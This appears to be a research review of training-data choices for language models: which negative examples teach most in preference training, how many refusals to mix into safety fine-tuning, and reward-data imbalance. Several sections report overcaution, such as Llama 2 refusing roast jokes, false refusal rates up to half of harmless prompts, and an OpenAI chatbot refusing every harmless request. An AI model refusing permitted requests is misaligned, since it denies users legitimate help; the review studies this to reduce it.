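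Balancing can't fix a training run that has failed for other reasons. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) trained models to sort interview transcripts into four categories of anxiety and depression symptoms. The imbalance was between the categories, not between good and bad answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, rebalancing raised the best score from 0.25 to 0.35 for DPO and from 0.32 to 0.38 for ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues. KTO scored 0.12 with or without rebalancing. Averaged across the four categories, it correctly identified exactly a quarter of the cases, the same as a model that assigns every transcript to one category.

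## Which bad examples teach the most

After deciding how much weight to give bad answers, a developer must still choose which ones to use. One approach in machine learning is to prefer near-miss negatives, bad answers that closely resemble good ones. The idea goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, on how a program could learn concepts from examples.

Suppose a program is learning what an arch is from arrangements of toy blocks. A single block on the floor isn't an arch, but it differs from one in too many ways for the program to learn which difference matters. Two upright blocks that touch each other, with a third on top, differ from an arch only in having no gap between the uprights, so the program can learn that the gap is required.

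### Near misses in a language model

Hamdan and Yuret tested whether plausible wrong answers are as useful to a language model. They trained two small add-ons, called heads, for the same model. The positive head learned to imitate correct answers to school science questions from a test called ARC, and the negative head learned to imitate wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the negative head's log-probability for each option from the positive head's, which penalized options that the negative head rated as probable.

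One of the questions asks which substance is a compound. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Positive head | Negative head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water (wrong) | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Table salt (correct) | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.3 |

The positive head alone would score salt water slightly above table salt. The negative head rates salt water as much more typical of wrong answers, so the combined score favours table salt.

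Going from 64 to 128 negative examples took only eight more training updates and raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of positive examples added less than one point on average. With all the data, the two heads together reached 81%, compared with 66% for the positive head alone. The learning curve looked similar when the original model replaced the positive head, so the result hardly depended on positive examples. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have known enough to answer correctly.

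A further experiment compared three sources of negative examples. Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other ARC questions and then by text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to 70%. One possible reason is that some phrases are likely after any question, and subtracting one head's score from the other's removes part of that advantage.

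The two-headed model was tested on choosing between ready-made answers, and it can't easily write its own. The test options also come from the same source as the training data. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the right ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. However, a language model wrote the wrong endings, so the negative head may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text.

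Separate heads also avoid the likelihood displacement that led Razin and colleagues to filter out the most similar pairs.

### The quality of the chosen answer

Researchers who study preference pairs usually ask how much worse the rejected answer should be. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two conflicting schools, one that maximises the difference in quality and one that prefers minimal differences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer matters much more than the size of the difference.

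Their theory starts from the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers to a request are drawn independently:

P(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × (P_chosen(answer) / P_rejected(answer))^(1/β)

P_chosen and P_rejected are the answer's frequencies among the chosen and rejected answers, and ∝ means "proportional to". In an invented example with β at 1, the reference model's answers are 10% excellent, 40% good, 30% poor and 20% terrible. The chosen answers are 50% excellent, 48% good, 1% poor and 1% terrible. The table shows how three sets of rejected answers would change the trained model. Each cell lists the shares from excellent to terrible.

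| Rejected answers | Trained model's answers |
|---|---|
| 5%, 25%, 60%, 10% (mostly poor) | 56%, 43%, 0.3%, 1% |
| 5%, 25%, 10%, 60% (mostly terrible) | 56%, 43%, 2%, 0.2% |
| 5%, 60%, 25%, 10% (mostly good) | 74%, 24%, 1%, 1% |

Pan and colleagues argue, correctly, that replacing poor rejected answers with terrible ones changes almost nothing. But the third row shows that near misses can still matter under the formula. Good rejected answers overlap with the chosen ones and move the model from good answers to excellent ones.

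To test the theory, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each request, ranked them with a reward model, and trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings of the answers. The table shows chat quality on AlpacaEval 2 when the requests came from UltraFeedback. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

| Answer that varies | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
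| Rejected (best answer chosen) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |
| Chosen (worst answer rejected) | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected answer made a difference of 3 points, while changing the chosen answer made a difference of nearly 11. A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, but a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen answers were identical.

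They also cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024), who sampled several answers to each request and always used the best one as the chosen answer. On several tasks, the results differed little whether the rejected answer was the worst of the rest or a random one. If this is right, the usual practice of pairing the best answer with the worst works mainly because it finds a good positive example.

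Pan and colleagues go further and say it would be unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. Their formula doesn't quite support this. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the trained model matches the chosen answers exactly. But at the common β of 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of an answer's frequency among the chosen answers to its frequency among the rejected ones to the tenth power. A kind of answer that is twice as common among the chosen answers then gets 1,024 times its original weight, before rescaling. A small but consistent difference could therefore take the model well beyond the examples.

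### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with bold section headings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1. The three-versus-two pairs taught the model to use more headings, but not when to stop adding them.

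The same approach worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an openly developed chatbot whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Its developers had built their preference pairs with much larger models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Geng and colleagues instead took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion, assuming that the larger model's answer was better.

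| Training | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 57.2 |
| Original preference data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |

In the last row, even the chosen answers came from a model that scored 11 points below the one in training. In a separate experiment, training a Llama model to imitate weak answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs that used those same answers as the chosen ones raised it to 64.5.

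Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameter vector and the ideal one. In this invented example, the ideal vector is (1, 0).

| Classifier | Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% |
| Better teacher | (0.3, 0.95) | 60% |
| Worse teacher | (0.1, 0.99) | 53% |
| Student plus better teacher | (1.1, 1.55) | 70% |
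| Student plus difference between teachers | (1.0, 0.56) | 84% |

Both teachers are worse than the student, and moving the student towards the better one makes it worse. But the teachers make much the same error, shown in the second number. Subtracting one teacher from the other removes most of that error and leaves a vector that points towards the ideal one. Teachers don't have to share their errors for this to work. Geng and colleagues prove that with enough parameters, the errors left after subtraction rarely reinforce the student's own, provided training stops in time.

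They also built 21 data sets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, and made little difference after that.

Two data sets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion. Training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

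### Why the worst answer is a poor choice

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, looked for the best pair to train on among many answers from the same model. The usual method is to sample about five answers, score them with a reward model and pair the highest with the lowest. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, chat quality rose from 45.2 with five samples to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400, even though sampling more should improve the preferred answer in each pair.

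The rejected answer caused the problem. Xiao and colleagues kept the best of the 400 answers as the chosen one and varied the score of the rejected one, measured in standard deviations from the mean score for that request.

| Rejected answer | Chat quality |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| 1 below | 48.3 |
| Mean | 48.2 |
| 1 above | 42.3 |
| 2 above | 28.4 |

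The model scored 23.8 before training, so it learned little from pairs of two excellent answers. The choice of bad example hardly mattered between the mean and 2 standard deviations below it, which agrees with Pan and colleagues. The sharp drop at the lowest score is harder to explain, because if the scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 400 would be only about 3 standard deviations below the mean. The worst answers may be failures of another kind, such as garbled or truncated text, which teach the model little about its ordinary mistakes.

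Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss of the combinations they tracked, but not the best chatbot. They argue that the loss provides little further training signal once the gap in scores is very large. However, the DPO loss doesn't use the reward model's scores, so this argument holds only if the two responses are also easy for the chatbot to tell apart.

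To fix this, they use the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random ones as the rejected answer. The worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the flat part of the table. With this method, chat quality generally kept improving up to 200 samples in all four models they tested, apart from a slight drop in one model after 100.

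### Answers from the model itself

All of Xiao and colleagues' pairs were on-policy, meaning that the model to be trained had written both answers. Off-policy answers come from people or other models. The two kinds work differently as negative examples, partly because lowering the probability of a model's own mistakes changes what users see, while bad answers from elsewhere are often improbable already. *Self-Steering Optimization* (2024) calls lowering their probability further meaningless, and the squeezing effect suggests it can do harm.

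The source of an answer can also reveal whether it is the good or the bad example. *DCRM* (2025) notes that some preference data sets pair answers from two different models and always label the stronger model's answer as the better one. These answers may differ in length, layout and common phrases as well as in quality, so the chatbot can reduce its loss by imitating the stronger model's style. Two answers from the same model share most of these stylistic features, so the chatbot has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

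Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples and negative examples help in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In one experiment, the best answers were the shortest, which the model rarely wrote. DPO did much better than imitating the chosen answers, and DPO on fresh samples did better still. When the best answers were of average length in another experiment, all the methods did about equally well. Negative examples were therefore most useful when the desired behaviour was far from what the model already did.

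An answer isn't a useful negative example just because it is on-policy. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and training pushes down whichever it writes. A's logit falls by 0.3 in 70% of cases and rises by 0.7 in the other 30%, so the average change is zero. Similarly, Pan and colleagues prove that when β is small, DPO with fixed chosen answers and random rejected answers from the current model is nearly the same as imitating the chosen answers. In their UltraFeedback experiment, chat quality was 37.6 with this form of DPO and 35.8 with imitation. A model's own answers become informative negatives when something, such as a reward model, picks out the bad ones.

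On-policy pairs can also fail when the model is weak. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with either on-policy or off-policy pairs and measured their chat quality.

| Model | Before | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

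After a round of off-policy training, a second round raised Zephyr's score to 33.3 with pairs of its own answers (on-policy) and to 23.8 with off-policy pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples first and high-quality ones later. A simpler explanation is that even a weak model's best answers aren't very good. The experiment doesn't show whether the chosen or the rejected answers made the difference, because both came from the same source.

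Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected answers, mixing in the model's own answers as negative examples until they made up 10% of the data. Chat quality rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were weak. Raising the share to 20% brought no further improvement. The 4.9-point gain was larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected answers, so the source of a negative example mattered more than its quality.

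Won and colleagues derive an ideal distribution for rejected answers. It assumes that the chosen answers resemble the reference model's own:

P_rejected(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × (P_ref(answer) / P_target(answer))^β

P_target is the probability the developer wants the answer to have. This is Pan and colleagues' formula, solved for the rejected answers. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are good and the target is 80%. With β at 1, the ideal rejected answers would be 20% good and 80% bad. With β at 0.1, they would be 47% good and 53% bad, only slightly worse than the model's usual output. A developer can't apply the formula directly, because it requires the target probabilities that training is supposed to produce. But it suggests that rejected answers should be ones the model might well write, with mistakes somewhat overrepresented.

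### Several bad answers for each good one

A request has many possible bad answers, so a developer could pair each good answer with several bad ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, using language models that recommend music, books and games. The positive example was the item a user chose next, and the negatives were items the user didn't choose.

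The DynamicPO paper compares three extensions of DPO on music data. The table shows how often each model ranked the right item first among 21 candidates. DynamicPO, the paper's own addition, selects the most informative negatives.

| Method | Best result without selection | With 19 negatives | With 19 and DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 63.3% (3 negatives) | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| MPPO | 69.2% (5 negatives) | 66.5% | 70.1% |
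| S-DPO | 67.5% (19 negatives) | 67.5% | 68.4% |

DMPO scored 62.2% with one negative example and lower with 19, even though its training loss kept falling. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to easy negatives, which the model already ranks far below the right item. These made up more than 90% of the negatives, and the share of hard ones rose from 6.3% to 7.6% during training, which means the model was getting worse at the difficult distinctions.

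DMPO compares the positive example with the average of the negatives. With 15 negatives, for example, the negatives together get the same weight as the positive, so each gets a fifteenth of the push. Easy negatives also raise the positive example's average lead, which shrinks the weight of the whole set. Suppose the positive example leads 14 negatives by 5 points each and is tied with the last, hard one. The average lead is 4.7, so the set has a weight of 0.009, and the hard negative gets a push of 0.0006, compared with 0.5 in an ordinary pair.

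S-DPO avoids this with a different loss:

loss = log(1 + [sum of exp(−lead) over all negatives])

An easy negative with a lead of 5 adds only 0.007 to the sum, while the hard one adds 1. The push on the hard negative is 0.48, almost as strong as in an ordinary pair. This explains why extra negatives didn't harm S-DPO.

DynamicPO keeps only the negatives that are more probable under the model than the positive example. If there are none, it sorts the negatives into three groups by probability and keeps the most probable group. On average it used 3.4 of 15 negatives. It also adjusts β for each one, but nearly all the improvement came from the selection.

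In recommendation, one item counts as right and the others as wrong, but a chatbot request can have many good answers, so the best number of negatives may be different for chatbots. Any loss that averages over negative examples will still dilute the effect of the hard ones.

### How far the results agree

Much of the dispute over wide and narrow gaps comes from different meanings of "gap". It can mean the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers as rated by a judge, the difference in their wording or meaning, or how strongly the model in training already favors the chosen answer. A correct solution to a sum and a copy with one wrong digit are far apart in quality but close in wording, while the reverse is true of two good poems on different subjects.

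Hamdan and Yuret used near misses that looked right but were plainly wrong. Xiao and colleagues got poor results from closely matched pairs in which both answers were excellent and even the label may be doubtful. So near misses can be the most informative negatives, while a model learns little from small differences in quality.

The weight DPO gives a pair depends only on the model's own lead. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training pairs by this lead, treating a smaller one as a sign of a harder pair. DPO gives these pairs more weight in the loss, but they are also harder to learn from. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that easy pairs made training converge faster and gave better results, while difficult pairs slowed it down. It links difficult pairs to likelihood displacement but argues against discarding them,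 because they can still be informative if handled well.

The studies of quality agree fairly well that the rejected answer has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, that making it even worse adds little, and that using the very worst answer can do harm. Their thresholds don't transfer between studies, because 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale and 2 standard deviations of a reward model's scores are different units.

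The disagreement about the chosen answer is harder to resolve. Pan and colleagues found steady gains from better chosen answers, while Geng and colleagues found that the gains stopped once those answers were as good as the model's own. Both started from the same model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, but they used different tests, which might explain the difference. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones raised chat quality by 10.7 points, but general knowledge by only 3.4 points and mathematics by 1.1. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, most of which measured knowledge, reasoning or programming.

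Even on chat quality, though, the weak answers did surprisingly well. Geng and colleagues trained a model on answers from the two small Qwen models, and it scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got with their best chosen answers. But Geng and colleagues used about 271,000 requests, compared with about 42,000 for Pan and colleagues, so the larger amount of data may have made up for the weaker answers. Training on both kinds of pair with the same requests would show whether it did.

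## How many refusals to put in a supervised training mix

Supervised fine-tuning uses no rejected answers, so the developer mainly has to decide how many refusals to mix in with ordinary answers. Several teams have varied the amount of safety data and measured both safety and false refusals, though their measures are not always comparable.

### Two experiments from 2023

Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples into 20,000 general ones. To make the safety examples, they randomly drew 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of which were refusals. Their main results are for LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model.

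When trained without any safety data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding only 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the training mix) were enough for a large improvement. Scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed, even with 2,000 safety examples.

To measure exaggerated caution, the researchers used 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" A model trained with 2,000 safety examples, 9% of the training mix, was overcautious on more than half of these prompts. The number of safety examples that did obvious damage was thus only two to four times the number that was enough.

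Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Nearly every sensitive-looking request in the mix had a refusal as its response, so each increase in the safety share added refusals and almost no examples of answering similar requests. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the safety share from the effect of having far more refusals than answers for such requests.

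Meta ran a much larger experiment of this kind while developing Llama 2. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus different portions of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. The charts label each version by the portion used, so "100%" means that all the safety examples were included, making up about 10% of the mix.

| Portion of the safety data used | Safety examples | Safety share |
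|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

As the share rose, the answers scored higher on average with a safety reward model, and the very worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta's researchers attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

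The false refusal rate on ordinary requests rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight among roughly 16,000 prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, it rose from 15% to 27%. Testing only ordinary requests would have made the problem look negligible.

The responses to one sample request, for comedy roast jokes, show the change in stages. With 10% of the safety data, the model wrote a joke and added a warning. With 25%, it said it couldn't help, then gave some jokes anyway. With half the data or more, it only offered advice about being respectful.

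Llama 2's 27% false refusal rate and the rate above 50% in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment came from similar shares of safety data, 10% and 9%. The prompts differed, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that the share alone doesn't determine how cautious a model becomes. Meta scored safety with a reward model in its experiment, so there is no violation rate to compare with its false refusal rates.

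### Model size

Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in a 13-billion-parameter model, but they did not study whether larger models need more or fewer safety examples. A year later, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported that the model with 8 billion parameters needed a larger proportion of safety data than the one with 70 billion to reach comparable safety. The larger model was better at distinguishing harmful requests from borderline ones, so it achieved a better combination of violation rate and false refusal rate. Meta used different mixes for different model sizes.

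A small model may therefore need more refusals and also overreact to them more. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found more overreaction in the smaller of two models. Training on adversarial requests alone raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from about 5% to 32–36% in an 8-billion-parameter model and to 44–55% in a 3-billion-parameter one.

### A share of what?

The results from 2023 have since become a rule of thumb. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that a training mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 5% figure is hard to apply elsewhere, partly because developers often train in stages, and the share of refusals depends on which stages they count.

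*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian model with 1.7 billion parameters that was first fine-tuned on 291,223 general examples, then given a separate round of safety training. An early attempt at that round increased the number of refusals to 1,539 but kept only 200 general examples, and the model refused half of the harmless test requests.

They then ran a more controlled comparison, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests and changing only the amount of general data. This varied the safety share while the ratio of refusals to those helpful examples stayed at 5.5 to 1.

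| General data in the mix | Refusals in the mix | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 0 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 1 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 2 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 1 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Mixing general data with the refusals greatly reduced false refusals, with little apparent loss of safety. Menezes and colleagues highlight the rise at 60%, but it is a difference of two prompts from the 50% result, and they trained only one model per setting. The evidence for an optimum between 40% and 50% is weak, as they acknowledge.

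Their final model was trained with 48% general data. On larger tests, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. They read the six answers to harmful requests that their software had not counted as refusals and found that only one was harmful.

Refusals made up 44% of the final safety round but only about 0.5% of all the fine-tuning examples. Neither figure is directly comparable with Bianchi and colleagues' 5%, because they mixed all their examples into a single stage. The counts are much closer, at 1,539 refusals here and 500 to 1,000 safety examples in theirs. For small models with no earlier safety training, a count may be a better starting point than a percentage, though two experiments are hardly enough to establish that.

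### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Adding safety data can also increase the violation rate. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that had already had safety training and were then fine-tuned for a particular job. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, so developers often add some safety examples to preserve the refusals.

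The researchers trained three chatbots on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, translation and programming. They added one safety example for every hundred task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 per task. The safety examples came from one of two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the violation rate, averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

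| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

At the same 1% share, random examples from Aegis cut Llama 3's violation rate by more than half, while random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues blame noisy data. One of the examples their method ranks lowest pairs a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with a supposedly safe answer that goes along with the idea. Training a model to imitate that answer makes it more likely to comply with such requests.

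DataRx, their selection method, looks for examples that would correct a weakness in the particular model. It uses the model's hidden states to score how much an answer resembles a refusal rather than a harmful reply:

refusal score = similarity to typical refusals − similarity to typical harmful answers

The typical refusals and harmful answers are averages over 100 examples of each. DataRx scores the safety answer in the data and the model's own answer to the same request, then ranks examples by the first score minus the second. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the safety answer scored 0.14 and the model's own answer −0.10, a difference of 0.24. If the model already refuses a request firmly, the difference is small or negative, and the example goes to the bottom.

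Part of the improvement comes from DataRx considering only examples in which a harmful request gets a refusal. The balanced selection in the table also starts by keeping only such examples, and it accounts for 31 of the 45 points by which DataRx beats random selection for Llama 3 on BeaverTails. The first thing to do is probably to check that safety examples are refusals. But even the balanced refusals left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than no safety data, so poor labels can't be the whole explanation.

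The researchers also varied the share of safety data while training on grade-school mathematics problems. With BeaverTails, the models became less safe as the share grew. With Aegis, a small amount sharply reduced violations, but adding more sometimes raised them again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the selected examples covered too few types of harm, so the models learned those patterns instead of a broader rule. They don't test this explanation directly.

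In most cases, safer models still refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A model whose violation rate is rising may therefore need fewer safety examples or different ones, and the rise alone is not evidence that it needs more of the same kind.

### Quality and coverage

Other recent work also suggests that the content of the examples matters more than their number. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared small and large safety collections on Llama 3.1 8B in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They first taught the model to follow instructions, then trained it on each safety collection separately. Their own set had 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless requests that looked harmful.

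| Safety data | Examples | Violation rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, complete | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random sample | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core, complete | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, complete | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
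| Their set, harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Their set, both halves | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Their set, harmless requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The two TRIDENT collections contain only harmful requests. Using 8 to 11 times as much of that data changed neither the false refusal rate nor the violation rate by more than 3 points. Replacing half of the harmful requests in the study's own set with harmless ones cut the false refusal rate by 29 points and raised the violation rate by about 2. WildJailbreak contains both kinds of request, and using much more of it lowered both rates.

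The false refusal rates are high because several of the tests consist of prompts designed to provoke refusals. The mixed set isn't the safest option in the table, and it is a better compromise than the TRIDENT data only if the developer will accept somewhat more violations.

Coverage matters even when the number of examples is fixed. Li, Yu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 1,200 harmful requests from the same collection. Their preferred method used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one for biological weapons, and picked short requests that together activated as many safety-related features as possible. The average violation rate across six tests was 8.9% with this method and 13.1% with random selection.

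Refusal examples need to cover different forms of request as well as different subjects. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to comply when the same request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide. A developer who counted only topics or examples would miss this gap.

The wording of the safety answers also changes their effect. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared a fixed refusal with replies written for each request. At the start of training, the fixed refusal produced a gradient in the model's output layer about eight times as large as the tailored replies did. The comparison used only four requests, but the difference is expected because the usual loss produces larger gradients for improbable tokens, and the fixed refusal was much less probable.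 Two mixes with the same share of safety examples can therefore give those examples very different effective weights, at least until the model has learned the fixed refusal.

Changing the amount of data doesn't always change which answers work best. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

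### What the model already knows

A safety example that is useful for one model may be redundant for another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues divided harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered led to fewer violations in all three chatbots. A model that answers many harmful requests can learn from most of a random sample, but one that already refuses nearly all of them may learn from only a few examples.

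Before any task training, the violation rate on one set of harmful requests was 9.5% for Qwen2.5, 12.8% for Llama 3 and 65.5% for Mistral. After task training with 1% of random Aegis data, Mistral's rate was still far higher than the others'. A percentage that preserves good safety training may be too small to make up for weak safety training.

The number of safety examples a model needs can also depend on how its pretraining data was filtered. While working on Llama 2, Meta's researchers noticed that models needed fewer if their original web text had been filtered less aggressively. They reported this as an observation, not as the result of a controlled experiment. One possible reason is that a model that has seen toxic text can recognise it more easily.

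Later training can undo the effect. After Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues safety-trained Qwen2.5 7B on their tailored replies, 29% of its answers to a set of harmful requests were harmful. Further fine-tuning on harmless data raised this to 59%. Other kinds of safety answers generally held up worse. A share of safety data that looks sufficient when training ends may therefore be too low if customers will fine-tune the model again. In the DataRx experiments, a tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made the loss of safety much worse on most tasks.

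### From error rates to numbers of people

The better choice between two mixes depends on how often users make harmful requests, as well as on the error rates of the resulting models. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is harmful. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests would refuse 9,990 of them. Even if it also refused every harmful request, about 91% of its refusals would be mistakes.

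Now suppose the developer can choose between two mixes.

| Mix | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less safety data | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| More safety data | 2% | 2% | 20 | 19,980 |

The second mix has the lower total error rate, 4% compared with 6%. But it prevents 30 harmful answers while adding 9,990 wrong refusals, or 333 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be reasonable if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but it is hard to justify if they would be rude jokes.

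A single score can hide this choice. Li, Yu and colleagues rank their mixes by an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Their recall is the share of harmful requests that don't get an unsafe answer, and their precision is 100% minus the false refusal rate. By that definition, the first mix has a precision of 99%. Precision usually means the share of refusals that are correct. If the first mix refuses the other 950 harmful requests, that share is under 9%. The second mix has the higher F1 score, and would have it however rare harmful requests were.

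The false refusal rate in this calculation also has to reflect how many of the users' harmless requests are borderline. Trained with all its safety data, Llama 2 wrongly refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and 27% of borderline ones. If 1% of harmless requests were borderline, the combined rate would be about 0.32%. If 10% were borderline, as might happen in a chatbot for nurses or security researchers, the same model would wrongly refuse about 2.7%, more than eight times as many.

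## Balance in reward models and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers serve as positive and negative examples, so the balance between the two depends on the reward data and on how often the model already succeeds. In an experiment at OpenAI, a small gap in the reward data ruined a chatbot.

### The chatbot that refused every harmless request

Mu and colleagues wanted a chatbot to follow a detailed policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Depending on the request, the chatbot was supposed to refuse briefly, refuse sympathetically or answer fully. The requests it was supposed to answer included borderline ones, such as classifying a hateful text.

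Annotators who knew the policy well collected four answers to each request and rated them from 1 to 7. When a brief refusal was the right response, a short and polite one got a 7, a long-winded one got less, and disallowed content got a 1. The instructions called for answers of varied quality but didn't specify how many harmless requests should have a refusal among the bad answers. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and a much larger set of comparisons about helpfulness. They then used it to train the chatbot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

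The chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation because only a third of the harmless requests in the reward data had a low-ranked refusal. The training set for the main experiments had 2,679 requests that should be briefly refused and 2,679 that should be answered. If each request in the first group has one good refusal and a third of those in the second group have one bad refusal, there are 2,679 good refusals and 893 bad ones, which matches the reported 3-to-1 imbalance.

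Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the other 99% contained no requests for unsafe content. Almost everything it learned about when to refuse must have come from that 1%.

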